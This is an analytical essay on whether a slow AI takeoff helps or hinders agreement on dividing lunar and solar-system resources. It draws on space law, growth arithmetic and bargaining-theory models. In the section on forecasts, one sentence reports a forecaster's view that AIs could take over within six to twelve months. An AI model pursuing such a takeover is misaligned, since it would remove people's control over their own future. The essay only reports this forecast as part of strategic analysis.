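# Slow AI takeoff and bargaining over space resources among many claimants

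## Takeoff speed, space claims and the law as it stands

Space resources are the materials and energy available beyond Earth, including water ice and metals on the Moon, minerals in asteroids, and sunlight. Apart from the sunlight that powers spacecraft, people use almost none of them today. Several governments and companies plan to mine the Moon, at first mostly for ice they could turn into rocket fuel, but no widely accepted treaty sets who may take how much. Advanced AI could make the lack of such a treaty matter much sooner, because AI that designs machines and runs factories might make industry in space far cheaper.

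Slow AI progress gives governments more years to negotiate over space resources before anyone can take them on a large scale, which should help them reach an agreement. It also gives more states and companies time to acquire rockets, robots and AI of their own. Each of them may want a share, and having more parties may well make an agreement harder to reach. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

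### Slow and fast takeoff

AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the economy over many years, with large effects visible well before growth peaks. In a fast takeoff, AI's economic and technical effects go from modest to overwhelming within months or a couple of years.

Other writers define slow takeoff differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counted a takeoff as slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days, a scheme included in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that better suits a question about economic power. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete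 four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over twenty years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the last: eight years, then four, then two, then one. The one-year doubling would then start six years after the four-year doubling starts. A more abrupt path could pass the test for a slow takeoff with a gap of only four years. So even a slow takeoff may leave governments less time than the word "slow" suggests, although growth would already look strange during the eight-year doubling, at 9% a year.

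Christiano expects a slow takeoff. He argues that developers will build weaker systems before stronger ones, and that the weaker systems will already be very valuable. Critics reply that some missing ingredient could separate a nearly useless system from an overwhelming one, much as a modest difference in brains separates chimpanzees from humans. Past economic growth mostly fits Christiano's view. AI Impacts checked estimates of gross world product and found only two exceptions, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. This is weak reassurance, because the records for those periods are sparse and the earlier exception seems to coincide with the start of farming, a change about as large as many people expect from AI.

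According to the online essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, "slow" in this debate has come to mean smooth, and a smooth takeoff could even be faster in calendar time. Negotiators need calendar time, so a smooth takeoff would not be enough by itself. The start date also matters. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if it begins soon, and that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it. If that is right, delaying takeoff would help much less than slowing it.

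The speed of takeoff does not by itself determine how widely the gains spread. One country could keep its lead throughout a slow takeoff by guarding its models and chip supply, and the gains from a fast takeoff could still spread widely if developers published their best systems. But speed does affect spread. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that when growth keeps accelerating, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger, even if everyone is on the same growth path. A slow takeoff therefore makes it easier for followers to stay close.

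### Why space resources could matter

In the near term, the resources at stake are small and local. The Moon's south pole has craters whose floors never get sunlight and so hold ice, and some crater rims nearby get almost constant sunlight for power. Such places are few, and several space programmes want them. Launch costs have also fallen, from roughly $50,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle to less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, according to *Space governance*, a profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

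The larger argument is about energy. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc about 6,400 kilometres in radius at a distance of 150 million kilometres, so it catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. (MacAskill and Moorhouse give "two-billionths", which is about four times too high.) Humanity's energy use is about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An economy whose energy use kept doubling would need all of Earth's sunlight after about thirteen doublings, and the Sun's full output after about thirty-one more.

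Under ordinary growth, large-scale use of space resources would be far off, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could bring it close. Human labour has always limited how fast factories can multiply. If AI and dextrous robots can do nearly all of that labour, including building more factories and robots, output could double every few years or even months. Industry growing that fast would run into physical limits on Earth, and past some point growth would have to move into space or stop. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on the planet, the waste heat alone would warm it by tens of degrees.

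They then argue that a first mover could turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance. A country or company with better AI and robots would reach the Solar System's resources first and use them to build more industry, which would gather more resources, until its economy dwarfed everyone else's. It could do this without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer in absolute terms. Their precedent is Russia, whose territory grew about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and which remains powerful because of that land. This supports the claim that early gains last, but gives less support to the claim about dominance, since Russia never came to dominate the world.

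The faster countries grow, the larger the share of resources a head start secures. Suppose two countries start from the same size, grow at the same rate and do not obstruct each other, but the second begins one year late. If both double every year, the leader holds about two-thirds of the resources when they run out. With a five-year delay, it holds about 97%. If each doubling takes four years, the same five-year delay leaves the leader with about 70%. Real competitors would not behave so neatly, and a leader might well obstruct a follower, but the leader's advantage still depends on the delay measured in doublings.

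All this assumes that AI will set off an unprecedented industrial expansion. 80,000 Hours calls the case for shaping the long-run future of space very speculative. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, takes the risk of permanent material superiority seriously. But it concedes that the relevant parties do not discuss large-scale expansion into space, presumably because they think it vanishingly unlikely within 10 to 30 years. If they are right, only a few craters will be at stake for a long time, and a poor agreement or none would be tolerable.

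### What the law permits

The basic text is the 1967 *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, known as the Outer Space Treaty. Article I makes space free for all states to explore and use, with free access to every area of the Moon and other celestial bodies, and adds that this use shall benefit all countries. Article II prohibits national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those activities. The treaty therefore covers private mining companies, and their governments answer for them to other governments.

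The treaty does not mention mining. The United States reads Article II as covering only resources in place, so nobody may own a crater, but a company may own and sell the ice it extracts. Opponents argue that extracting the ice appropriates part of the Moon by use, and that this is hard to reconcile with the requirement that use benefit all countries. The head of Russia's space agency said in 2020 that privatising the Moon would be illegal. Because the treaty does not define "national appropriation", the American reading is tenable but not required.

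The United States passed a law in 2015 that recognises private ownership of extracted space resources, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates followed with their own. According to the National Space Society's *COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025), whether such laws are consistent with Article II of the Outer Space Treaty was still in dispute at the 2025 session of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS).

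A working group under COPUOS has been trying to narrow the disagreement since 2021. Its October 2025 draft separated points of broad agreement from additions that individual members wanted. One possible addition was a sentence stating that extraction does not inherently constitute national appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) reproduces this sentence with rival wordings still in brackets. In September 2026 the group's chair published a consolidated draft. According to Ünüvar's *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (2026), the new draft selects, combines or drops earlier alternatives, but states are still negotiating it, and the principles will not be binding. The group has already been working for five years, longer than the four-year doubling in Christiano's test.

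The Artemis Accords support the American position on extraction. They are a set of principles tied to Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, and eight states signed them at the outset. NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020) affirms that extraction is not inherently appropriation under Article II, so some extraction could still count as appropriation. The text also provides for safety zones, areas around an operation where others should give notice and coordinate before they enter. A zone should match the hazard, change with the operation and end when the operation does, and signatories promise to respect free access. But an operator who worked a good site for decades could keep a zone there for just as long.

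The Accords have little legal force. They describe themselves as a political commitment and apply to the activities of civil space agencies, and the signatories agreed that the text is not eligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty. They grant nobody title to anything and place no duty on states that have not signed, including China and Russia, which have a rival lunar programme. Their influence comes from practice, because the American reading becomes harder to dispute if enough states act on it and few object.

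Even the treaty places only limited constraints on states. An amendment binds only the states that accept it, so a majority cannot impose an allocation on a reluctant space power. Any party can also withdraw on one year's notice, and at the height of a takeoff, world output could double in that year.

### Claimants, veto holders and what they might divide

A claimant is a state, firm or other body that seeks a share of space resources, whether or not it can reach them. For example, a country with no rockets is a claimant if it asks for part of the revenue. A veto holder is a party whose refusal is enough to stop an agreement or make it worthless.

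Some vetoes come from procedure, as in COPUOS, which decides by consensus, so any member can hold up a text. According to the Secure World Foundation, a space-policy organisation, the United States rejected the phrase "developing countries" in February 2026 in favour of "countries in special situations". China and several other delegations wanted to keep the older phrase, and later compromises failed to win consensus.

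Other vetoes come from capability. Whatever the voting rules, a pact to leave an asteroid alone would achieve little if one state that can mine it stays out. A state with no space programme could block a text in COPUOS but could not stop the United States and China from agreeing terms with each other. A company's refusal should matter little if its government will withhold the authorisation that Article VI requires, but more if the company can move to a country with laxer rules.

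Slower AI progress probably adds claimants. Whether it also adds veto holders depends on how far the capability spreads, where the parties choose to negotiate, and what the allocation covers. An allocation is any rule on who may use which resources or who shares in the proceeds.

| What the parties would divide | Rule today | Whose refusal could ruin a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Mining sites, such as icy craters at the lunar south pole | Free access and no appropriation of the ground; ownership of extracted material in dispute | Any state able to land and dig there |
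| Safety zones around operations | Voluntary notice and coordination under the Accords; a general treaty duty of due regard for other states' interests | Operators nearby, whether or not their states have signed |
| Shares of revenue | Only the general clause on benefit to all countries | States whose companies earn the revenue |
| Shares of sunlight | No specific rule beyond free use | States able to build solar collectors in bulk |

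Sunlight is the largest resource and the one the law covers least. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a collector in space still belongs to whoever owned it at launch, but Article II prevents any state from appropriating the region it occupies. A few collectors would deprive nobody, but a swarm dense enough to catch most of the Sun's output would leave latecomers with very little. The treaty has no rule for when, between those two cases, free use becomes appropriation.

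## What slower AI progress does to the time for bargaining

The bargaining window is the period in which an agreement on space resources can still bind those able to take them. It closes once a state or company can take most of the resources whatever the others do. Slower AI progress keeps the window open longer. But during the extra time the balance of power can change, the parties learn more about who is likely to win, and they have less reason to hurry.

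### How pace sets the length of the window

Suppose large-scale extraction needs industry a thousand times as large as today's, which takes about ten doublings. The time for bargaining then lasts about ten years if industry doubles every year, and about forty if it doubles every four years. The thousandfold figure is an illustration, because nobody knows how much industry extraction would need. But a requirement ten times larger would add only about three doublings, so the doubling time matters much more than the exact requirement.

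Doubling times would probably not stay constant. If the first takes four years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all ten fit into eight years. If the doubling time instead stops shrinking at one year, the ten take fourteen years. Both paths pass Christiano's test, so a takeoff can count as slow and still leave much closer to ten years than to forty for bargaining.

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses three phases of an "industrial explosion": AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories copy themselves, and finally machines build things with atomic precision. The paper considers a case for doubling times of a week and the limits that natural resources would set. At that rate, the ten doublings in the illustration would take ten weeks.

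Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy would double in size roughly every year, which matches the ten-year window. The estimate uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to help show how fast an economy could copy itself if labour were free. In an interview with Forethought, Binder gives roughly the same doubling time even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Binder also argues that competition makes restraint unstable. If so, governments could not easily lengthen the window by choosing to grow slowly.

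This estimate applies only once AI and robots do nearly all the work, and the years before that add to the time for bargaining. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, robot production now doubles about every three years on average, and ten doublings at that rate would take thirty years. Much faster growth can't happen until new factories are built. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears in robot joints, currently limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year. But that is about thirty times present output, which leaves room for nearly five doublings, and Epoch AI expects the limit to rise.

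Forecasters disagree widely about when rapid growth will begin. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly by 2027 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, who had expected a slow takeoff, now predicts very rapid progress very soon and thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

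In a November 2026 debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the median date for full automation at 2040. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put that chance above 50%. Both agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if the world may need a global treaty on AI.

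Growth could still be fast after a late start. In an earlier interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave timelines of 2045 or later but thought the economy would eventually double every year or two. If annual doublings began in 2040, industry would have grown a thousandfold by around 2050. Negotiators would have more than twenty years from now, but over half of that time would come before the boom, when governments may struggle to take the subject seriously.

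Many economists expect slower growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. At 5%, the economy would double in about 14 years and would take about 140 years to double ten times. Moll and Imas make no claim about growth in 2080 or 2100, so the 140-year figure is an extrapolation and not their forecast, but it shows how far apart the two camps are.

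Moll and Imas are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, so they disagree with the technologists mostly about how quickly new abilities will raise output. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, sees the same divide among people who argue about AI risk. Many of the least worried people expect general AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft would make in each calendar year. That measure suits space resources too, because mining an asteroid requires hardware as well as software. The dispute shows little sign of ending soon. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes the two groups as far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground.

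Diplomacy also takes time, however fast industry grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the technology of the past century arriving ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought they would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. The COPUOS working group's first five years would take up half of a ten-year bargaining window but an eighth of a forty-year one. AI advisers could speed up drafting and analysis, but leaders would still need to understand what they were signing, and legislatures and international bodies would still keep their schedules.

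### Gradual and sudden shifts in power

Fighting destroys things, so two sides should always be able to find a division they both prefer to fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why they sometimes fight anyway, even when each knows exactly how strong the other is. A side that expects to grow stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's terms. The declining side foresees that its rival will demand more later, so it may fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

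Suppose the benefits in dispute are worth 100 points in total, a conflict would destroy 10 of them, and the winner would take the rest. The declining side now has a 70% chance of winning, so fighting is worth 63 points to it. Next year its chance will fall by 40 points, to 30%. The rising side will then be able to secure 63 points by fighting and will not accept less, which leaves at most 37 for the declining side. Since 63 is more than 37, the declining side fights now. (This ignores the benefits of the single year in between, which matter little to patient governments.)

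If the shift comes in eight steps of 5 percentage points each, the rising side will have a 35% chance of winning after the first step and can then secure 31.5 points. That leaves up to 68.5 for the declining side, which is more than the 63 it could get by fighting, so the two sides can settle. The margin is also 5.5 points at every later step. In general, if a conflict destroys a fraction *d* of the total and the chance of winning shifts by Δ in one step, patient parties fight when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If *d* is a tenth, they fight when the shift is more than about 11 percentage points.

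"Fighting" here can mean any wasteful use of power that lets a party lock in a share, including measures short of war. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and of officials who accept some waste to shield a policy from their successors. A government that feared falling behind in space might sabotage a rival's factories, cut off its supply of chips or rush to occupy the best sites.

When growth is slow, power shifts less each year. If two economies start equal and only one grows, doubling in a year raises its share of their combined output from 50% to 67%, a shift of 17 points. If doubling takes four years, its share rises by only about 4 points in the first year. If the chance of winning matched the share of output, the faster shift would be above the 11-point threshold and the slower one well below it. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance,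 describes research by Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro suggesting that economic growth has usually shifted power mildly and gradually, as when Japan and Germany rose in the 1980s.

But small steps add up, and a declining side can look beyond the next one. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2017) finds that relatively slow shifts can also cause war if they persist over many periods, sometimes after a delay. This changes the result for the eight steps. If each step takes a year and both sides discount the future by 5% a year, the declining side should fight at once, because fighting is worth 63 points to it. Peace would be worth only about 57, even if the declining side received all the benefits until the shift was complete and 37% of them from then on.

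The two sides can settle at every step if they instead discount the future by 10% a year, or by 5% a year if each step takes four years. Slow progress therefore prevents this kind of conflict only if it is slow compared with how far ahead governments look, and unusually patient governments could be more dangerous here than short-sighted ones. The political scientist Tingley similarly concludes that when bargaining strength is about to shift, a greater chance of continued interaction makes war more likely, because the declining side cares more about the bad years ahead.

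Space resources are also hard to bargain over because they can be a source of power as well as a prize. A state that gives up good mining sites today may have less bargaining power later and have to give up more. But Powell discusses an earlier result by the political scientist James Fearon, in which the parties never fight as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. The stronger side keeps asking for a little more, and each time the weaker side would rather agree than fight.

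Conflict returns if some concession causes a large jump in power, as control of a mountain pass might in a territorial dispute. When fighting destroys a tenth of the benefits, a jump of about 11 points is again enough to ensure conflict. One icy crater would hardly shift power that much, but the first self-replicating factory in space might. Slow progress makes such a jump less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a single invention can matter greatly even in a slowly growing economy.

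### What uncertainty about the winner is worth

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a case for agreeing before anyone knows who will win, using the example of a bargain between the United States and China. Without a deal, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take nearly everything, and ends up with 10,000 units of resources while the other gets 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so a rise from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to them as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000. Both therefore strongly dislike gambling with their share.

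At even odds, the gamble yields about 5,000 units on average, but each side would accept a much smaller sure amount instead. The base-10 logarithm of 10,000 is 4 and that of 1 is 0, so the average is 2. Since 10² is 100, each side values the gamble at 100 units. An equal split would give each side 5,000 units for certain. The surplus, which is what the parties together gain from a deal compared with no deal, is the full 10,000 units minus the 100 that each side needs to accept a deal, or 9,800. More generally, a side with a chance *p* of winning values the gamble at 10⁴ᵖ units.

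| Favourite's chance of winning | Value of the gamble to the favourite | Value to the other side | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (even odds) | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

With a 90% chance of winning, the favourite still prefers an equal split, since 5,000 is more than 3,981. Above roughly 92%, it would rather gamble on winning than split equally. Some deal remains possible at any odds short of certainty, but the terms become very unequal. At 99%, the favourite insists on at least 91% of everything.

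The expected surplus shrinks as the parties learn who is likely to win. If they start at even odds and news then makes one of them a 90% favourite, the surplus falls from 9,800 to 6,016. News can also raise the surplus by making a lopsided contest more even, but on average the surplus still falls. Suppose the favourite's chance is 90% and the next piece of news is equally likely to move it to 81% or 99%. The surplus would become either 8,256 or 879, an average of about 4,570, compared with 6,016 before the news.

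A favourite may still want to wait, because it expects its bargaining position to improve. Forethought replies that the weaker side can offer it a larger share to settle now. If the two sides would always split the surplus equally, a 90% favourite would get about 6,990 units today, while waiting for the news would be worth about 7,490 to it, even after allowing for the risk. Waiting would be worth only about 1,350 to the weaker side, so both would prefer an immediate deal that gives the favourite 8,000 and the weaker side 2,000.

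These figures depend heavily on the assumption that value is logarithmic. A government that valued every extra unit equally would think an even gamble worth about 5,000 units and would see no gain in splitting the total. Logarithmic values may suit a government that mainly wants to survive and prosper, but they are a much worse fit for one that wants to fill the Solar System with its own institutions. The calculation also leaves out the cost of conflict, which would make a deal more attractive whatever the odds.

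Another assumption is that both sides agree on the odds. In practice each may overrate its own chances, but in this model only extreme overconfidence would rule out an equal split. Even if each side put its own chance at 90%, both would accept 5,000 units.

The model also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, which fits a fast takeoff better than a slow one. A five-year head start gives shares of 97% and 3% with one-year doublings, or 70% and 30% with four-year doublings. If these shares replace the 10,000 and 1, and the odds on who leads stay even, the surplus is about 66% of the total with one-year doublings and only about 9% with four-year doublings, compared with 98% in Forethought's example. Slower progress therefore makes losing less bad, which reduces both the value of a deal as insurance and the harm from failing to agree.

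Slow progress may or may not delay the moment when the odds become clear. Followers stay closer to the leader when growth is slow, which should keep the outcome open for longer. But a slow takeoff would also be visible early. If one country built most of the world's robots and rockets for fifteen years, everyone could guess the likely winner long before large-scale extraction began. In a fast takeoff, the odds might stay close to even until a few months before one side won.

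The time to bargain for an equal split between two powers runs from when governments take the prospect seriously to when one side's chance of winning passes 92%. Slower progress probably lengthens that period, because governments would see large effects of AI while the followers were still close to the leader. The period could still be much shorter than the whole window. A forty-year window might contain ten years of real uncertainty followed by thirty in which the favourite has little reason to share equally.

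More time also brings information that makes agreement easier. A government that misjudges its rival's strength may offer too little and provoke an avoidable conflict. Governments that watched each other's industry for years would make fewer such mistakes. But better information would not remove every reason to fight, as Powell shows with the run-up to the Second World War. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more confident about what kind of adversary it faced and concluded that it was unwilling to satisfy him.

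An early deal also has to hold once one side could win by breaking it. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objects that powerful parties have often broken agreements once they became stronger than the other side. This is Powell's commitment problem again, and Forethought takes it seriously because sanctions and a bad reputation matter little to a state that is about to control nearly everything.

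One possible answer is for both powers to grow at the same pace and punish small violations before they become decisive. This works only if each can see what the other is building, no single violation is enough to win, and both care about future cooperation. Slower growth makes it less likely that a single violation would be enough, and it gives engineers time to test ways of monitoring compliance. It helps less if a state can build the decisive technology in secret, a danger that Forethought also raises. Forethought is more hopeful than not that such a deal could hold, but fairly unsure.

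### Hard bargaining without a deadline

Extra years can also tempt the parties to hold out for better terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models two states that must choose between two treaties, one favouring each state. Either treaty is better for both states than none, but neither state benefits until one gives way. After that, each could gain in the short run by cheating, and only the threat of retaliation deters it.

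If the treaty will last a long time and both states care about the future, it is easier to enforce, because a cheater would lose a lot from retaliation. But the shadow of the future, in Fearon's words, "appears to cut two ways," because it also makes both states hold out longer for better terms. Those terms are worth more when the winner will enjoy them for longer, and conceding next year is almost as good as conceding today.

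In the model, if neither state concedes at once, the average wait for an agreement is *D* / [*r*(1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *D*)] years. Here *D* is how much more a state gains each year from its better treaty than from its worse one, on a scale from 0 to 1, *r* is the discount rate, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the yearly costs to each state of having no treaty. In Fearon's example, *D* is 1, each cost is 5 and the discount rate is 10%, so the average wait is one year and the states agree within a year about 63% of the time. If the discount rate is 5%, the average wait is two years.

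How much states lose each year without a treaty matters as much as how patient they are. With the discount rate held at 10%, cutting each state's yearly loss from 5 to 1 raises the average wait from one year to five. This is discouraging for space resources, because nobody mines the Moon yet. Governments lose almost nothing from a year without an agreement, while the terms could matter for centuries. Slow AI progress prolongs the period in which they lose so little by waiting.

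The lack of a deadline has a similar effect. Fearon also considers cases where the gains from cooperation end after a certain time, as when central banks act together to support a currency. The less time the states have to enjoy those gains, the sooner they tend to agree, because holding out uses up a larger share of them. The pace of AI progress changes how much time states have to reach an agreement on space resources, though probably not how long the agreement is meant to last, which would be indefinitely under either a slow or a fast takeoff. A year of stalling uses up a tenth of a ten-year window but only a fortieth of a forty-year one, and a leader who expects to leave office before the window closes can leave the concessions to a successor.

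Fearon points out the model's main weakness, which is that real negotiators can usually choose among many more than two treaties. When states can make any offer they like and know each other's position, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement, however patient the states are. With private information, predictions vary. Some models predict a quick deal. In others, a tough state proves that it is tough by holding out, and it has to hold out longer when delay does it less harm. The two-treaty model fits disputes over revenue or sunlight poorly, because negotiators can divide these into shares of any size. It fits a dispute over a few good craters better. The 63% figure also comes from the least efficient outcome the model allows, and other outcomes bring quicker agreement.

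Extra time helps little if nobody expects an agreement to be enforceable. States that see no way to check compliance have no reason to bargain seriously, and Fearon expects them to discuss monitoring, sign vague texts or not negotiate at all. The non-binding principles that COPUOS is discussing could be an example, although governments also have other reasons to prefer loose wording at this stage. For states worried about compliance, the time useful for bargaining begins only when inspectors or satellites can identify who is extracting what.

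A longer window can make agreement more likely even if the parties take longer to settle. Suppose the chance of agreement is the same every year and the average wait is five years. The parties then agree within ten years about 86% of the time, and within forty years almost always. The average wait would have to grow to twenty years to bring the chance of agreement within forty years down to 86%. In Fearon's formula, that would happen if the yearly loss from having no treaty fell to a quarter of its former level, which is plausible while large-scale extraction is still decades away. But the loss would rise as extraction came closer, giving the parties more reason to settle, unless one of them had by then become so likely to prevail that it no longer wanted to share.

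## How slower AI progress adds claimants

Slower AI progress can add claimants in two ways. A longer bargaining window gives more followers time to acquire rockets, robots and capable AI. And when industry grows slowly, a follower that starts late has capacity that is a larger fraction of the leader's, so other claimants have more reason to take its claim seriously.

### How lags translate into claimants

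Suppose five followers start 1, 3, 5, 8 and 12 years after the leader, and each then grows along the same path. As in the earlier illustration, the window closes once the leader's industry has doubled ten times. If that takes two years, only one follower starts in time. If it takes ten years, four do, and if it takes forty, all five do. The table gives each follower's capacity as a share of the leader's.

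| Follower's lag | Two-year window (doubling every ten weeks or so) | Ten-year window (doubling every year) | Forty-year window (doubling every four years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 50% | 84% |
| 3 years | Too late | 13% | 59% |
| 5 years | Too late | 3% | 42% |
| 8 years | Too late | 0.4% | 25% |
| 12 years | Too late | Too late | 13% |

Some followers arrive in time but are too small to matter. If a follower needs at least a tenth of the leader's capacity to matter, none qualifies in the two-year window, two do in the ten-year window and all five do in the forty-year window. This threshold is arbitrary, but a threshold of one quarter gives a similar pattern of none, one and four.

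The leader's share also shrinks with slower progress. In the ten-year window, the leader has about 60% of everyone's combined capacity, more than all its followers together. In the forty-year window, it has about 31%, less than its two nearest followers together.

This argument assumes that lags are fixed in years, which may be wrong. If a follower stays three doublings behind, however long a doubling takes, it trails by three years in the ten-year window and by twelve in the forty-year one. It has an eighth of the leader's capacity in both cases, so slower progress doesn't help it. Some delays are fixed in years, such as those from training engineers, building a launch site or passing a law. Others probably shrink when technology moves faster, because a follower can copy software or buy better robots.

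The history of satellites gives a rough check. The Soviet Union launched the first one in 1957. The United States followed within four months and was the only state to do so in the first two years. After ten years, only France had joined them. After forty years, Japan, China, Britain, India and Israel had also launched satellites on their own rockets, which made seven followers, not counting states that inherited Soviet rockets. More time did bring in more states, though slowly, and Britain had already cancelled its rocket programme by the time it launched the only satellite it put up on its own rocket.

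Lags in AI are much shorter. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) puts European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. AI has also advanced much faster than rocketry did, so lags may well shrink as progress speeds up. The comparison is loose, because software is easier to copy than a rocket engine and more people have a commercial reason to copy it. But it suggests the table overstates how many followers slower progress would add.

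### States that can reach the Moon and states that have signed up

Five states have made a soft landing on the Moon: the Soviet Union and the United States in 1966, China in 2013, India in 2023 and Japan in 2024. Russia tried again in 2023, but its lander crashed. About a dozen states have launched satellites on their own rockets, and neither group is growing quickly.

Diplomatic groups grow much faster. The Artemis Accords, the American-led principles that endorse extraction, had eight signatories in October 2020 and 70 by July 2026, according to *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026). Uzbekistan became the 77th on 19 October, as Shaw (2026) reports in *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*. By then, 18 countries had signed in less than ten months.

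Any government may sign the Artemis Accords, whether or not it has a space programme or plans for the Moon. Only three of the 77 signatories, the United States, India and Japan, have landed there. Many of the rest seem to want a say in the rules, a scientific partnership or good relations with the United States. Representatives of 30 countries attended the signatories' May 2026 workshop in Lima on matters such as keeping missions from interfering with each other, according to NASA (2026). The Accords had 67 signatories at the time.

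China and Russia lead the International Lunar Research Station, a planned base near the Moon's south pole. People's Daily's *How is China exploring space together with the world?* (2026) puts its membership at 17 countries and international organisations, plus more than 50 research institutions. The Secure World Foundation counts 13 countries. Senegal, Serbia and Thailand belong to both camps, which together included 80 countries in July 2026.

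Many of the station's partners have promised little. Earlier, Marc Julienne of the French research institute IFRI noted that China had signed a cooperation agreement on the station with only one country, Egypt. South Africa and Pakistan had signed memoranda of understanding, while Venezuela, Belarus and Azerbaijan had signed only joint statements. SpaceNews reported that other partners included a Colombian astronomy association, a Kyrgyz university and an Indonesian satellite company. It also reported that China has hoped for 50 countries, 500 institutions and 5,000 researchers. China is still well short of that target.

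The station could still turn some partners into real claimants. Pakistan's first lunar mission was a 6.5-kilogram satellite that rode to the Moon on China's Chang'e-6 spacecraft in 2024. According to People's Daily's *China's space program opens new frontiers for international collaboration* (2026), Pakistani and Chinese engineers worked on it together, and it ran for 55 days instead of the planned five hours. China is also organising a constellation of 30 small satellites between Earth and the Moon, due to launch around 2030, which will survey lunar resources among other tasks. Yan (2026) reports in *Reaching for the stars, together* that participants will pay their own costs but get free instruments from China, and that Thailand, Serbia, Egypt, Senegal and Indonesia have joined.

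A country can learn a lot about the Moon's resources this way without being able to reach them. Pakistan gained experience building satellites, but it still needed a Chinese rocket and spacecraft to get to the Moon. If China withdrew its help, Pakistan's claim would again rest on law and diplomacy alone.

Even the leaders in lunar exploration are running late. In May, NASA expected more than a dozen lunar landings over the next 18 months, but by late October none of the four American robotic landers planned for 2026 had launched (Foust 2026, *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*). China postponed Chang'e-7, which will look for ice near the moon's south pole, until 2027 (Kovac 2026, *China delays ambitious Chang’e 7 mission to find water on the moon*).

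NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, was relieved that China's lander was delayed. He argued that it could have denied others access to some of the most interesting spots, because few places near the pole would make a good base. If he is right, a state can become a serious claimant to a crater with a single lander, years before it can mine anything. The Outer Space Treaty guarantees free access, so the lander would give China no right to exclude anyone, but others might still keep their distance to avoid damaging it.

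### Companies and the laws that back them

Private companies have only just learned to land on the Moon. Every private lander that reached the surface before 2025 crashed or tipped over (Space Daily, *Every private lander that reached the lunar surface before 2025 either crashed*, 2026). Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost then landed upright in March 2025 and operated for a full lunar day. Intuitive Machines landed near the south pole a few days later with a NASA drill for finding ice, but the lander fell over and the drill never dug. Landers from the Japanese company ispace crashed in 2023 and again in 2025.

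Firefly plans to send another lander to the Moon's south pole in 2029, and the lander has passed its critical design review (Dinner, 2026, *Private Blue Ghost moon lander passes critical review ahead of 2029 launch*).

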